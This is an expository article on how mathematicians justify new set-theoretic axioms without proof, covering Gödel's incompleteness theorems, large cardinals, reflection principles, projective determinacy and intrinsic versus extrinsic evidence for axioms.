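# How new mathematical axioms are justified without proof, and what this means for machine reasoners

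## Why mathematics needs axioms that cannot be proved

An axiom is a statement that mathematicians accept without proof and use to prove other statements. For a long time they could hope that a short, well-chosen list of axioms would settle every question in a given field. In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel proved that no consistent list can do this even for the arithmetic of whole numbers, provided that a computer could check whether any given statement is on the list. Mathematicians have since proposed many new axioms, most of them about very large infinite sets. The accepted axioms do not imply the new ones, so the new ones have to be justified by something other than proof. The same limit applies to a computer program that reasons from fixed axioms, which would need reasons other than proof to accept a system stronger than its own.

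### Two axiom systems

Mathematicians justify a theorem by deriving it from earlier results, which are themselves derived from still earlier ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Independence and Large Cardinals* describes axioms as the statements at which this regress stops. A formal system, or theory, consists of a list of axioms and some rules of inference, all explicit enough that a machine can check whether a given sequence of lines is a proof. A theory is consistent if no proof in it ends in a contradiction. It is sound if everything it proves is true, which is a stronger property. A statement is independent of a theory if the theory neither proves nor refutes it.

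Peano arithmetic (PA) is the standard theory of the whole numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. Some of its axioms fix how counting, addition and multiplication work. The rest express the principle of induction, which is that if 0 has some property, and n + 1 has it whenever n does, then every number has it. There are infinitely many induction axioms, one for each property that the language of arithmetic can express.

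The standard theory of sets, ZFC, is named after Ernst Zermelo, Abraham Fraenkel and the axiom of choice. Early set theorists assumed that every property determines a set, but Bertrand Russell's paradox shows that this assumption is inconsistent. The set of all sets that are not members of themselves would be a member of itself exactly if it were not. Zermelo published a more careful list of axioms in 1908, and others completed it. Most of the axioms guarantee that certain sets exist. There is an empty set and an infinite set; any two sets have a pair, any set has a union, and any set has a power set, the set of all its subsets. Separation gives the set of all members of a given set that have a given property, and replacement gives the set of values that a definable function takes on a given set. For any family of non-empty sets that do not overlap, the axiom of choice gives a set with exactly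 one member from each. Mathematicians can represent numbers, functions and spaces as sets, so ZFC serves as the usual foundation for mathematics, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Set Theory* explains.

Philosophers traditionally justified the choice of axioms by saying either that they are self-evident or that they define what the subject is about. On either view, an optimist could expect every mathematical truth to follow from such axioms, but Gödel's theorems made that optimism hard to sustain.

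### The second incompleteness theorem

For a theory T, let Con(T) be the arithmetical sentence that no proof in T ends in a contradiction. A sentence about proofs can belong to arithmetic because Gödel gave every formula and every proof a code number, so that "x is the code of a proof of the formula with code y" becomes a relation between whole numbers that anyone can check by calculation. Con(T) is then the statement that no number is the code of a proof in T of 0 = 1. This is a universal arithmetical statement, meaning a statement that every whole number has some mechanically checkable property.

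The second incompleteness theorem states that a consistent formal system T containing elementary arithmetic cannot prove Con(T), the statement that T is consistent. The entry *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the reasoning.

1. Gödel constructed a sentence G for which T proves the equivalence "G if and only if T does not prove G".
2. Suppose T proved G. Since T can verify any actual proof by calculation, T would also prove "T proves G", and so, by the equivalence, not-G. Hence if T is consistent, T does not prove G.
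3. Step 2 is itself elementary reasoning about numbers, and T can reproduce it. So T proves "if Con(T), then G".
4. If T proved Con(T), it would therefore prove G, and by step 2 it would be inconsistent.

A proof within T of Con(T), the statement that T is consistent, would give little reassurance, because an inconsistent theory proves every sentence, including its own consistency statement. Löb's theorem of 1955 extends the limit on what T can prove about itself from consistency to soundness.

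Con(T) can be expressed as a concrete claim about a computer program. BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence* lists a series of explicit Turing machines (idealised computers with a finite table of instructions) that search through all proofs in ZF, which is ZFC without the axiom of choice, and halt only if they find a proof of 0 = 1. ZF is consistent exactly if such a machine runs for ever. In August 2025 the smallest known machine had 432 states. On October 21, 2026, Vladimir Reshetnikov reduced the number to 215, with a formalization by the AI model Claude. The program would fit on a few pages, yet if ZF is consistent, it cannot prove that the program never halts. If the machine halted, that would show that ZF is inconsistent, but running it for any finite time without a halt would not show that ZF is consistent.

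Adding Con(T) as an axiom does not solve the problem. Let T₁ be T with this axiom added. T₁ proves Con(T) in one line, but Con(T) rules out contradictions only in proofs from the original axioms, not in proofs that use Con(T) itself as a premise. T₁ is still a formal system containing arithmetic, so the theorem applies to it too: if T₁ is consistent, it does not prove Con(T₁). Adding Con(T₁) gives T₂, which has the same limitation. Combining T₁, T₂, T₃ and so on into one theory does not help either, because a machine can still list the combined axioms, so the theorem still applies.

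In *On the Question of Absolute Undecidability*, Koellner calls such gaps benign, on the grounds that anyone with good reason to accept PA has equally good reason to accept Con(PA), and so knows how to fill the gap whenever it reappears. A statement that is unprovable in one system may still be provable by other acceptable means. Gödel pointed out in 1931 that moving from numbers to sets of numbers settles Con(PA), because the natural axioms for sets of numbers prove it. Those axioms cannot prove their own consistency, but the axioms for sets of sets of numbers prove it, and so on up.

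### The levels of the universe of sets

Set theorists arrange sets in a sequence of levels, and the universe of sets, V, is everything that appears at some level. V0 is the empty set. Each next level is the power set of the one before, so V1 has one member, V2 has two, V3 has four, V4 has sixteen and V5 has 65,536. The levels are indexed by the ordinals, which continue the counting numbers past the finite. At a limit, where there is no immediately preceding level, the new level collects everything in the earlier ones. The first limit is Vω, which contains just the finite sets whose members, members of members, and so on are also finite. Its theory is essentially arithmetic. The next level, Vω+1, in effect contains the real numbers, and Vω+2 the functions on them. Most standard mathematics takes place in these three levels.

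Two axioms of ZFC, infinity and replacement, already extend the height of this structure. The other axioms hold in Vω, and adding infinity in effect means assuming that Vω exists as a set. With infinity but without replacement, the axioms hold in Vω+ω, and replacement implies that this level exists too. Each addition lets us prove that the earlier axioms are consistent. The natural next step is an axiom stating that there is a level at which all of ZFC holds.

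An inaccessible cardinal supplies one. A cardinal is a measure of the size of a set, and an uncountable cardinal κ is inaccessible if nobody can reach it from below by either of two routes:

- a set with fewer than κ members has fewer than κ subsets;
- fewer than κ sets, each with fewer than κ members, have a union with fewer than κ members.

Together these conditions keep every level below Vκ, and every set in Vκ, smaller than κ. The axioms of ZFC all hold in Vκ. Infinity holds because Vω comes well before Vκ. If a set appears at some level below κ, its power set appears within two further levels, still below κ, so the power set axiom holds. Replacement is the hardest to verify. Suppose x is a set in Vκ and a function assigns to each member of x some set in Vκ. Each value appears at a level below κ, and there are fewer than κ values because x has fewer than κ members. By the second condition,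 any collection of fewer than κ levels below κ has an upper bound below κ. So all the values lie in a single level below κ, and the set of them appears at the next. The remaining axioms are easy to check.

Vκ is therefore a set in which every axiom of ZFC is true. Rules of inference preserve truth, and 0 = 1 is false in Vκ, so no proof from ZFC ends in 0 = 1, which is what Con(ZFC) means. By the second incompleteness theorem, ZFC therefore cannot prove that an inaccessible cardinal exists, unless ZFC is inconsistent. ZFC also cannot prove the weaker statement "if ZFC is consistent, then adding an inaccessible keeps it consistent", because ZFC with an inaccessible, which proves Con(ZFC), would then prove its own consistency.

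Axioms that assert the existence of such enormous sets are called large cardinal axioms, and inaccessibles are among the smallest large cardinals. A Mahlo cardinal is an inaccessible cardinal κ with inaccessibles packed so densely below it that every unbounded set of ordinals below κ contains one, provided the set contains all its limits below κ. Larger cardinals are defined using elementary embeddings. An elementary embedding j maps each set in V, the universe of all sets, to a set in some class M, so that a statement is true of given sets in V exactly when it is true of their images in M. The class M must contain every member of its members, and j must move at least one set, meaning that it maps the set to a different one. The smallest ordinal that j moves is called its critical point.

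- A measurable cardinal is the critical point of such an embedding.
- A Woodin cardinal is an inaccessible κ such that, for every subset A of Vκ, some smaller cardinal is the critical point of embeddings that preserve A, and whose M agrees with V, up to any chosen level below κ.
- A supercompact cardinal is a κ that is the critical point of embeddings whose M contains all sequences of its own members of any length one cares to name.

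These definitions look nothing like the definition of an inaccessible cardinal, but they imply far more. If κ is measurable, one can show that κ is inaccessible, and that M resembles V closely enough for κ to be inaccessible in M too. Since j(κ) is greater than κ, M has an inaccessible below j(κ). By elementarity, V must then have an inaccessible below κ. Repeating the argument gives a great many inaccessibles below κ.

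### Measuring strength

Set theorists compare such axioms by consistency strength. Hamkins (2022), in *Nonlinearity and illfoundedness in the hierarchy of large cardinal consistency strength*, defines S as at or below T if some fixed base theory, such as PA, proves "if Con(T), then Con(S)". Two theories are equiconsistent if each is at or below the other. A convenient test in practice is that S is strictly weaker than T if T extends the base theory, is consistent and proves Con(S). S is at or below T because, if S were inconsistent, T could verify the proof of a contradiction in S by calculation, and so would contradict itself. T is not also at or below S, because then the base theory together with Con(S) would prove its own consistency. The test puts PA below ZFC, ZFC below ZFC with an inaccessible cardinal, and that theory below ZFC with a Mahlo cardinal. Koellner's list continues upward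 through measurable and Woodin cardinals to supercompact ones and beyond.

The theories that mathematicians actually propose seem to fall into a single line under this ordering. Logicians can construct pairs of theories that are incomparable, but they use sentences contrived for the purpose. *On the hierarchy of natural theories* (2021) treats the pattern as empirical, since nobody has a precise definition of a "natural" theory from which to prove it, and Hamkins argues that reasonably natural exceptions exist. Even without exceptions, the line would rank theories only by strength, and it includes theories that contradict one another, according to the encyclopedia's entry on large cardinals.

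### Two ways of being independent

Adding Con(T) to a sound theory T increases its consistency strength, but adding the negation does not. If T with not-Con(T) led to a contradiction, T would prove Con(T), which a consistent T cannot do. So T with not-Con(T) is consistent if T is. It is a simple example of a consistent theory that is not sound, because it proves that T contains a contradiction when T contains none. Anyone who knows that Con(T) is independent of T also knows that Con(T) is true. Con(T) is a universal arithmetical statement, so if it were false it would have a counterexample. T could verify the counterexample by calculation and would therefore disprove Con(T).

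The continuum hypothesis is independent of ZFC in a different way. Georg Cantor, the founder of set theory, conjectured in 1878 that every infinite set of real numbers is the same size as either the set of whole numbers or the set of all real numbers. In 1938 Gödel constructed L, a restricted universe of sets built in stages, where each stage adds only those subsets that can be defined from the stage before. The axioms of ZFC and the continuum hypothesis both hold in L. In 1963 Paul Cohen invented forcing, a method of enlarging a model of set theory in a controlled way, and used it to produce models in which the hypothesis fails. Hence, if ZFC is consistent, it remains so when either the hypothesis or its negation is added, and neither of the resulting theories is stronger than the other. Independence therefore does not indicate whether the hypothesis is true. Large cardinal axioms do not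 settle the question either. A 1967 argument by Azriel Levy and Robert Solovay shows that measurable cardinals leave it open, and the argument extends to all the familiar large cardinals. Whether the question has an answer at all is in dispute.

Questions from ordinary mathematics can also behave like Con(T). One example, from the analysis of the real line, is whether all projective sets are Lebesgue measurable, meaning that each has a well-defined length. The projective sets are the sets of real numbers obtained from simple (Borel) sets by finitely many projections and complements. The negative answer holds in L, and adding it to ZFC does not increase the theory's consistency strength. Adding the positive answer gives a theory with exactly the consistency strength of ZFC plus an inaccessible cardinal. Choosing between the two answers therefore also means choosing how strong a theory to trust.

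### Gödel's two kinds of reason

Gödel (1947), in *What is Cantor's Continuum Problem?*, gave two kinds of reason for adopting a new axiom. The first, which philosophers now call intrinsic, comes from the concept of set. If sets are what one gets by repeating the operation "set of", then the concept itself suggests axioms that extend the repetition further. One such axiom is that an inaccessible cardinal exists. This amounts to claiming that everything obtainable by the existing methods of forming sets is itself a set, to which those methods can be applied again.

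The second kind of justification, extrinsic, is based on an axiom's consequences. Gödel thought that an axiom with no intrinsic necessity could still be accepted for its "success", by which he meant that it makes some theorems much easier to find and prove, even though mathematicians can also prove them without it. His example was the use of real numbers to prove facts about whole numbers, many of which mathematicians later confirmed by elementary methods. He wrote that an axiom with enough successes of this kind would deserve acceptance at least in the same sense as "any well established physical theory". *On Forms of Justification in Set Theory* (Barton, Ternullo and Venturi, 2020) argues that the boundary between intrinsic and extrinsic justification is not sharp, though most of the debate still uses the distinction.

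Neither kind of reason is a proof. To derive an axiom from the concept of set, someone would first have to write down premises that describe the concept, and those premises would themselves be axioms. Success doesn't prove an axiom either, because a false premise can have any number of true consequences. Gödel seems to have recognized this difficulty. In 1947 he wrote that studying an axiom's success makes possible "a decision about its truth", but in the 1964 revision, which Koellner quotes, he changed this to "a probable decision".

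## Reasons drawn from the concept of set, and where they stop

Whether an axiom follows from the concept of set depends on what that concept is. Most set theorists and philosophers work with the iterative conception, on which sets form in stages and a set appears only after all its members have appeared. The levels of V are these stages. This conception explains what goes wrong in Russell's paradox, which concerns the set of all sets that are not members of themselves. A set's members appear before it does, so no set is a member of itself, and Russell's set would have to contain every set. No stage comes after all the others, so this set never forms.

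Many of the ZFC axioms follow quickly, and Maddy (1988) collected the arguments from the literature in *Believing the Axioms. I*. If two sets have appeared by some stage, their pair appears at the next. The members of a set's members appear before the set does, so their union appears no later than the set itself. Any part of the set also appears no later than the set, which gives separation. The set of all these parts therefore appears one stage later, which gives the power set axiom. Infinity is less straightforward because it requires a stage after infinitely many others. Writers now often treat such a stage as part of the picture, but Maddy doubts that they would if Cantor had not first risked assuming infinite sets and found that mathematicians could reason with them.

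### Choice, replacement and self-evidence

The axiom of choice fits the stages less well. It says that for any family of non-empty sets that do not overlap, there is a set containing exactly one member of each. The members of this choice set are all available early enough, but critics dispute whether the set exists when nobody can define it or give a rule for it. Defenders answer that sets exist whether or not anyone can define them, but that view does not follow from the stages. Zermelo argued in 1908 that only the axiom's self-evidence could explain how widely mathematicians had already used it. Some had used it without noticing, including the French analysts Baire, Borel and Lebesgue, who were among its harshest critics.

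Replacement is harder still to get from the stages. If a function assigns a stage to each member of a set, replacement requires a stage later than all of these, but the idea of forming sets in stages doesn't imply that the stages go on that long. They could stop at Vω+ω, where the other axioms hold. The logician Joseph Shoenfield argued that if we can visualize a set as a single object, we can also visualize the corresponding collection of stages as a single object, and so go beyond it. Machover (1998), in *Iterative conception of set*, called this a "surreptitious invocation" of a different idea, limitation of size, on which a collection is a set unless it is too big. Limitation of size supports replacement directly, since a function has no more values than its domain has members. It supports the power set axiom less well, since power sets are much larger than the sets they come from. George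 Boolos, who wrote a classic exposition of the iterative conception, held that it justifies most of the axioms and that a second conception, named after Gottlob Frege and John von Neumann, justifies the rest. *Boolos on the justification of set theory* (2007) disputes that the second conception justifies those remaining axioms any better than the iterative conception does.

So even the standard axioms do not all come from one clear idea, and appeals to self-evidence have not justified the rest. In 1883 Cantor called it a "law of thought" that every set can be well-ordered, meaning arranged so that every non-empty part of it has a first member. Other mathematicians did not find this obvious, and by 1895 Cantor had decided that it needed a proof. Gödel changed his mind about a different axiom, which states that every set belongs to L. In 1938 he called it "a natural completion of the axioms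 of set theory". By 1944 he thought that it conflicted with the concept of set, because it keeps the universe as small as possible and the concept implies the opposite.

An axiom can have an intrinsic justification without being self-evident. Koellner (2008), in *On Reflection Principles*, points out that the reasoning from a concept to an axiom may be long, and that the concept itself may turn out to be defective, as Frege's did. On this view, an intrinsic justification is meant to be definitive, but only as long as the underlying conception is tenable.

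### From an indescribable universe to Mahlo cardinals

The best-known attempt to derive new axioms from the concept of set starts from the idea that the universe of sets, V, is too large for any description to single it out. If V has some property, then some level Vα must already have it, since otherwise we could describe V as the first in the sequence of levels to have it. Axioms of this form are called set-theoretic reflection principles. Gödel told the philosopher Hao Wang that every axiom of infinity should in the end be derivable from the "extremely plausible" principle that V is indefinable.

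Azriel Levy proved in 1960 that reflection is a theorem of ZFC for properties that mention only sets. Conversely, McCallum (2017), in *Which Axioms of Set Theory Are Intrinsically Justified?*, notes that this kind of reflection, together with the other axioms, implies infinity and replacement. Infinity follows because V is not empty and every set in it is a member of some other set. By reflection, some level shares this property, so it cannot be empty or have a last level below it, and must be infinite. Koellner (2003), in *The Search for New Axioms*, judged reflection the most successful of three approaches to justifying standard set theory.

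New axioms appear once the properties may also mention classes, which are collections of sets that may be too large to be sets themselves.

1. In V, the power set of a set is a set, and no function defined on a set takes values that climb past every ordinal. Let "function" here cover every class of ordered pairs, whether or not anyone can define it. By reflection, some Vκ has the same property, and κ is then inaccessible.
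2. V still has this property, and it also contains κ. Reflecting both facts together gives a second inaccessible above κ. Repeating the step gives inaccessibles above every ordinal.
3. Let C be any unbounded class of ordinals that contains all its limits. Reflecting the property in step 1 together with the fact that C is unbounded gives an inaccessible α such that C has members arbitrarily close below α. So α is a limit of C and belongs to C. Every such class therefore contains an inaccessible.
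4. The conclusion of step 3 is itself a property of V. Reflecting it gives a Mahlo cardinal.

Step 1 needs undefinable classes because without them, reflection guarantees only that no *definable* function reaches κ from below, and an undefinable one might. But the iterative conception may not allow such classes. Bagaria and Ternullo (2023) argue in *Intrinsic Justification for Large Cardinals and Structural Reflection* that it does not, because on that conception the universe is never complete. If it were, it would form a set at a further stage. So there is no finished totality for arbitrary classes to be parts of. Ralf Schindler showed in 1994 that the weakest reflection principle he knew to yield large cardinals fails if every class has to be definable in terms of sets alone. Anyone who rejects undefinable classes therefore loses this reason for believing in even the smallest large cardinals.

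William Tait proposed avoiding the problem by building the universe from below. If the level reached so far has a property that no lower level has, this counts as a warrant for adding another level. A level that yields no further warrants must satisfy reflection. Every level is an ordinary set, so its classes are just its subsets and cause no difficulty. Koellner objects that this method could justify any cardinal one cared to name. For example, if "this level contains no supercompact cardinal" counted as a warrant for going on, the method would yield a level with a supercompact cardinal. McCallum (2014), in *Intrinsic Justifications for Large-Cardinal Axioms*, replies that only warrants based on the undefinability of V should count. This restriction is principled, but it requires undefinability to be part of the concept of set, and Boolos's account of the iterative conception did not include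 it.

### Koellner's limit

Even if these doubts can be met, William Reinhardt found a contradiction in the natural way to get stronger axioms, which is to reflect properties that mention classes of classes as well. For each ordinal β, take the class of all ordinals below β, and let A be the collection of all these classes. In V, every member of A has an upper bound. Reflecting this statement to a level Vα replaces each member of A with the part of it that lies in Vα. When β is α or more, that part is the class of all ordinals in Vα, which has no upper bound there. So the statement is true in V but false at every level.

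Tait's remedy was to reflect only statements that cutting down cannot upset in this way. These statements cannot say, for instance, that two classes are different, because two different classes can become the same when cut down. Koellner worked out how strong the resulting principles are, which depends on what "for every" ranges over in the reflected statements.

- If it ranges over sets and classes of sets only, the principles all hold at some level below the Erdős cardinal κ(ω), provided that κ(ω) exists.
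- If it also ranges over all classes of classes, the principles are inconsistent.

Restricting the range to the classes of classes that Koellner calls closed restores consistency, but the principles then fall below κ(ω) again. Slightly looser restrictions of the same kind bring the contradiction back.

A colouring of κ assigns one of two colours to each finite set of ordinals below κ. The cardinal κ(ω) is the smallest κ such that, for every colouring, there is an infinite set X of ordinals below κ whose finite subsets of the same size all have the same colour. For example, all pairs from X share one colour, and all triples share one colour, which may differ from that of the pairs.

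The proof uses κ(ω) to construct a countable model M of set theory with an elementary embedding j of M into itself. Let c be the critical point of j, and suppose a statement is true at level c of M. Since c is less than j(c), the statement is true at some level below j(c). By elementarity, it is also true at some level below c. So level c satisfies reflection, and Koellner transfers this result from M to a level of V below κ(ω). The restrictions on the statements are needed because j may change the classes that a statement mentions.

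This greatly limits the new axioms that these reflection principles can justify. The existence of κ(ω) is compatible with the claim that every set belongs to L, so they are too. Dana Scott proved in 1961 that the existence of a measurable cardinal is incompatible with it. The principles therefore cannot imply that a measurable cardinal exists. They also cannot imply that all projective sets of real numbers are Lebesgue measurable, since that is false in L.

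The theorem assumes that κ(ω) exists, which ZFC cannot prove if it is consistent. Someone who hopes to reach measurable cardinals by reflection has little reason to reject this assumption, because the existence of a measurable cardinal implies that κ(ω) exists. A more serious limitation is that the theorem covers reflection principles of Tait's general form, including extensions to classes of transfinite order, but not everything that might be called a reflection principle. Koellner doubts that anyone can define the notion precisely enough to prove a theorem about all of them, and instead challenges others to find a reflection principle that the iterative conception justifies and that is stronger than κ(ω).

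The inconsistent cases also limit how far we can trust intrinsic reasons in general, because they show that a principle can seem to belong to the concept of set and still be false. Tait was trying to spell out what that concept already contains, and some of the principles he considered turned out to be inconsistent.

### Attempts to go further

One response to the challenge is to leave classes whole and restrict only the sets. The idea is that a statement about sets and classes that is true in V should remain true when "set" refers only to the sets in some Vα. This simple version fails. In V, if two classes differ, some set belongs to one and not to the other. But two classes may differ only in sets outside Vα, so that statement becomes false when "set" is restricted to Vα.

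McCallum compares two repairs. His own earlier principle excludes the problematic statements, those that claim that some set exists within the scope of a quantifier over classes, and its strength stays below κ(ω). A principle that Sam Roberts published in 2017 keeps all the statements but restricts the classes to a selection that still yields every subset of Vα. This principle is far stronger. It implies that there are cardinals well beyond the measurable ones, and McCallum shows that a natural extension of it reaches supercompact cardinals. He also shows that both principles can use the same restricted selections of classes, so they differ only in which statements they reflect. He takes this as some support for the view that the strong principle is intrinsically justified if the weak one is. He leaves open the alternative that there are two defensible stopping places, one below κ(ω) and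 one at about the level of supercompact cardinals.

Similarity of wording is weak evidence here, because some contradictory reflection principles differ only slightly in wording from consistent ones. Reinhardt's defence of strong axioms is another example. He treated V as one of several candidates for the universe of sets, all of which should satisfy the same truths. Koellner points out that the same reasoning supports an elementary embedding of V into itself that moves some set, which Kenneth Kunen proved impossible in ZFC. McCallum accepts that defenders of such principles need some extrinsic evidence to be sure the principles are consistent. Bagaria and Ternullo add that nothing in the iterative conception favours his choice of statements and selections of classes over others.

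Their own candidate is structural reflection, which Bagaria develops at length in *Large Cardinals as Principles of Structural Reflection* (2023). A structure is a set with some relations on it, such as a graph or an ordering. The principle is that for every definable class of structures of the same type, there is a level Vα such that for each structure A in the class, however large, some structure B in both the class and Vα embeds elementarily into A. This resembles the Löwenheim–Skolem theorem, by which every infinite structure in a countable language has a countable part that satisfies the same statements. Structural reflection also requires the small structure to have the property that defines the class.

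The principle's strength depends on how complicated the class definitions may be. For classes whose definitions need only one unbounded "for every set", it is equivalent to the existence of a supercompact cardinal. At the next level of complexity, it is equivalent to the existence of an extendible cardinal, which is larger. Variants match large cardinals from inaccessibles up to some of the strongest known, and Bagaria conjectures that every known large cardinal axiom is equivalent to some form of structural reflection.

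Structural reflection avoids Schindler's dilemma because it uses only definable classes. But Bagaria and Ternullo answer "yes and no" to the question of whether it is intrinsically justified. The iterative conception gives no reason to expect elementary embeddings between large and small structures. One can argue that the universe is so rich that some structures must resemble one another, but this richness is an additional idea about sets.

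They also doubt that "intrinsically justified" is a clear notion, since nobody has explained well what it means to derive an axiom from a concept. They consider a more modest standard, which the philosopher Charles Parsons calls intrinsic plausibility. An axiom is intrinsically plausible if it seems true to people before they have an argument for it. Its credibility can then rise or fall depending on how well it organizes more particular results. Structural reflection does well by this standard because it organizes many separate axioms. But organizing other results is a kind of success, so that part of its support is not intrinsic.

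The concept of set gives little support to axioms asserting that measurable cardinals exist. In a footnote added in 1966, Gödel wrote that it had "not been made clear yet" that such axioms follow from the concept in the way Mahlo's do. According to Maddy, set theorists most often argued from uniformity: the smallest infinite cardinal meets every condition in the definition of a measurable cardinal except uncountability, and such properties should recur among larger cardinals. But a property of a small number need not recur among larger ones, since 2 is the only even prime. Maddy found little intrinsic evidence for measurable cardinals but found the evidence from their consequences extremely persuasive. The case for most of the larger cardinals likewise rests largely on what they imply and how they fit with the rest of mathematics.

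## Evidence from an axiom's consequences

Mathematicians usually believe a theorem because they believe the axioms it follows from. In a talk to the Cambridge Mathematical Club on March 9, 1907, Bertrand Russell argued that the order is reversed at the foundations of mathematics. Logicians were deriving 2 + 2 = 4 from long and obscure chains of symbolic logic, although everyone was more certain of the sum than of the logic. Russell explained that these derivations show only that the logical premises imply the sum. Since we already know the sum is true, this gives us a reason to believe the premises. Russell called this the regressive method and thought scientists discover general laws in substantially the same way. Patton (2017), in *Russell's Method of Analysis and the Axioms of Mathematics*, finds a precedent in the logician William Stanley Jevons, who in 1874 treated the axioms of mathematics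 as only probably true.

In *Principia Mathematica*, Russell and Alfred North Whitehead wrote that the reason for accepting an axiom is "always largely inductive". They gave three conditions:

- many nearly indubitable propositions follow from the axiom;
- there is no equally plausible way for those propositions to be true if the axiom is false;
- nothing that is probably false follows from it.

Frege's axioms failed the last of these. They implied the laws of arithmetic, but they also led to Russell's paradox.

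Zermelo defended the axiom of choice in a similar way in 1908. Besides appealing to its self-evidence, he listed seven theorems and problems that he thought nobody could deal with without it. One of the theorems says that if we can list the members of each of the sets A1, A2, A3 and so on, then we can list all their members together. The obvious proof begins by choosing a list for each set, which takes infinitely many choices. According to Maddy, Bartel van der Waerden used the axiom in the 1930 textbook *Modern Algebra*, abandoned it in the second edition of 1937 on the advice of Dutch colleagues, and restored it in the third edition of 1950 because other algebraists had protested so strongly. The episode shows that algebraists needed the axiom, but Russell had asked for consequences that people already knew to be true, like the one in his example. Many of the theorems that van der Waerden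 lost have no proof without choice.

Maddy's *Believing the Axioms. II* (1988) collects ten kinds of evidence that set theorists draw from an axiom's consequences and connections. These kinds of evidence differ in whether anyone can check the consequence without assuming the axiom.

- Sometimes mathematicians can. The axiom may imply a theorem that they already know, or one that they later prove from ZFC. It may also give a new proof of an old theorem, or make the old theorem a special case of a new one.
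- Sometimes ZFC cannot settle the matter. The axiom may extend a pattern that begins in weaker theories, solve an old problem, prove something that people had conjectured, or fill the gap in a faulty proof that had seemed basically right.
- The other two kinds are explanatory power and unexpected connections with other theories.

Maddy points out that scientists recognize roughly the same kinds of evidence. She does not explain why such evidence should lead to the truth, and notes that philosophers of science had not explained this for science either.

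### Infinite games

The strongest case of this sort is for projective determinacy, an axiom about infinitely long games. Each game is defined by a set A of infinite sequences of whole numbers. Two players, I and II, take turns choosing a whole number, starting with player I, and together produce an infinite sequence. Player I wins if the sequence belongs to A, and otherwise player II wins. Set theorists use such sequences to represent real numbers, so A counts as a set of reals.

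A strategy specifies a player's choice in every possible position. It is a winning strategy if the player who follows it wins whatever the opponent does. For example, if player I wins when the sequence contains infinitely many even numbers, then choosing 0 every time is a winning strategy for player I. Now suppose that A contains only the sequences on some list a1, a2, a3 and so on. Then player II can win by choosing, on each turn n, a number different from the one that an has in that place, because the resulting sequence differs from every sequence on the list.

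A set A is determined if one of the two players has a winning strategy. In a game that always ends after ten moves, for example, we can show that one player has a winning strategy by working backwards from the final positions. This argument doesn't work for infinite games, because they have no final positions. But in 1953 David Gale and Frank Stewart proved that A is still determined if player I can win only by reaching a position that guarantees the win whatever moves follow. Suppose player I has no winning strategy. Then player II can answer every move in a way that still leaves player I without one, since otherwise player I would already have had one. If player II keeps doing this, player I never reaches a position that guarantees the win, so player II wins.

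Gale and Stewart also showed that the axiom of choice yields a set that is not determined. Choice lets us arrange all strategies in a transfinite sequence, with fewer strategies before each one than there are real numbers. We go through them in order and decide which outcomes belong to A. Each strategy is compatible with as many outcomes as there are real numbers, so at every step some of them are still undecided. If the strategy is for player I, we keep one such outcome out of A, and if it is for player II, we put one into A, so every strategy loses at least once.

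The axiom of choice therefore contradicts the claim that all sets of reals are determined, which Jan Mycielski and Hugo Steinhaus introduced in 1962. They proposed it as something that might hold in a smaller universe, not as a truth about all sets. The undetermined set above comes from a vast number of arbitrary choices, and the construction doesn't define it. Projective determinacy (PD) makes the claim only for projective sets, which have fairly simple definitions. Even its strongest supporters did not call PD self-evident, and until the mid-1980s they defended it almost entirely by its consequences.

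### What the axioms say about projective sets

One of these consequences concerns the sizes of sets, and its proof uses a game to get information about a set. Let A be a set of infinite sequences of 0s and 1s. Player I now plays finite strings of digits, player II plays single digits, and player I wins if the digits, written one after another, form a member of A. Morton Davis showed in 1964 what follows if A is determined in this game.

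1. Suppose player I has a winning strategy. Different choices by player II then lead to different sequences, and all of them are in A. So A contains a copy of the set of all 0–1 sequences, and is as large as the set of all real numbers.
2. Suppose instead that player II has a winning strategy, and take any x in A. At some position that agrees with x so far, the strategy must rule x out: whatever further piece of x player I adds, player II's reply differs from the next digit of x. Otherwise the two players could produce x, and player II would lose.
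3. After that position, each digit of x is the opposite of the reply that player II would give. So the position determines x. There are only countably many positions, and A is therefore countable.

Coding the strings as numbers turns this into a game of the original kind, and if A is projective, the new game's set is too. PD therefore implies that no projective set is a counterexample to the continuum hypothesis. In the same year, Mycielski and Stanisław Świerczkowski showed that determinacy also implies Lebesgue measurability.

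Projective sets form levels. A projection is the shadow that a set in the plane casts on a line. The first level consists of the projections of Borel sets, called analytic sets, and the complements of analytic sets. The second level consists of the projections of those complements and the complements of these new projections. Higher levels are built the same way, so each level has a projection side and a complement side.

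A third question about these sets concerns uniformization. To uniformize a set B in the plane is to select exactly one point of B on each vertical line that meets B. The axiom of choice implies that such a selection exists. Uniformization holds for one side of a level if every plane set B on that side has such a selection that also belongs to that side.

Nikolai Luzin and Mikhail Suslin proved in 1917 that all analytic sets are Lebesgue measurable, and Motokiti Kondô proved in 1937 that uniformization holds for projections at the second level, but progress then stopped. Luzin had written in 1925 that "one will never know" whether all projective sets are as well behaved as the analytic ones, and independence proofs later showed that ZFC cannot answer the question. Koellner's *Large Cardinals and Determinacy* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2013) sets out what is known. The table compares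 ZFC alone with ZFC plus PD and ZFC plus V = L, the axiom that every set belongs to Gödel's universe L.

| Question | ZFC alone | With V = L | With PD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are all projective sets Lebesgue measurable? | Not settled | No, some at level 2 are not | Yes |
| Does every uncountable projective set contain a copy of the set of all 0–1 sequences? | Not settled | No, some complements at level 1 do not | Yes |
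| Where does uniformization hold? | Complements at level 1, projections at level 2, not settled above that | Complements at level 1, projections at every higher level | Complements at odd levels, projections at even levels |

The answers under V = L come from a well-ordering of the real numbers that is definable at level 2 and in which every real has only countably many predecessors. The set of points (x, y) in the unit square for which x comes before y in this ordering is not Lebesgue measurable. Each horizontal line meets the set in only countably many points, so if the set were measurable, its area would be 0. But the set contains all but countably many points of each vertical line in the square, so its area would also be 1.

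V = L and PD contradict each other, and both settle many questions that ZFC leaves open. V = L even settles the continuum hypothesis, which PD does not. So the number of questions an axiom settles cannot be the reason for preferring PD.

### From large cardinals to determinacy

In a second approach, alongside determinacy, Robert Solovay proved in 1965 that if a measurable cardinal exists, then all projections at level 2 are Lebesgue measurable. ("Measurable" has a different meaning in each term.) Determinacy of the analytic sets has the same consequence, which suggested that a measurable cardinal might imply this determinacy too. Donald Martin proved in 1970 that it does.

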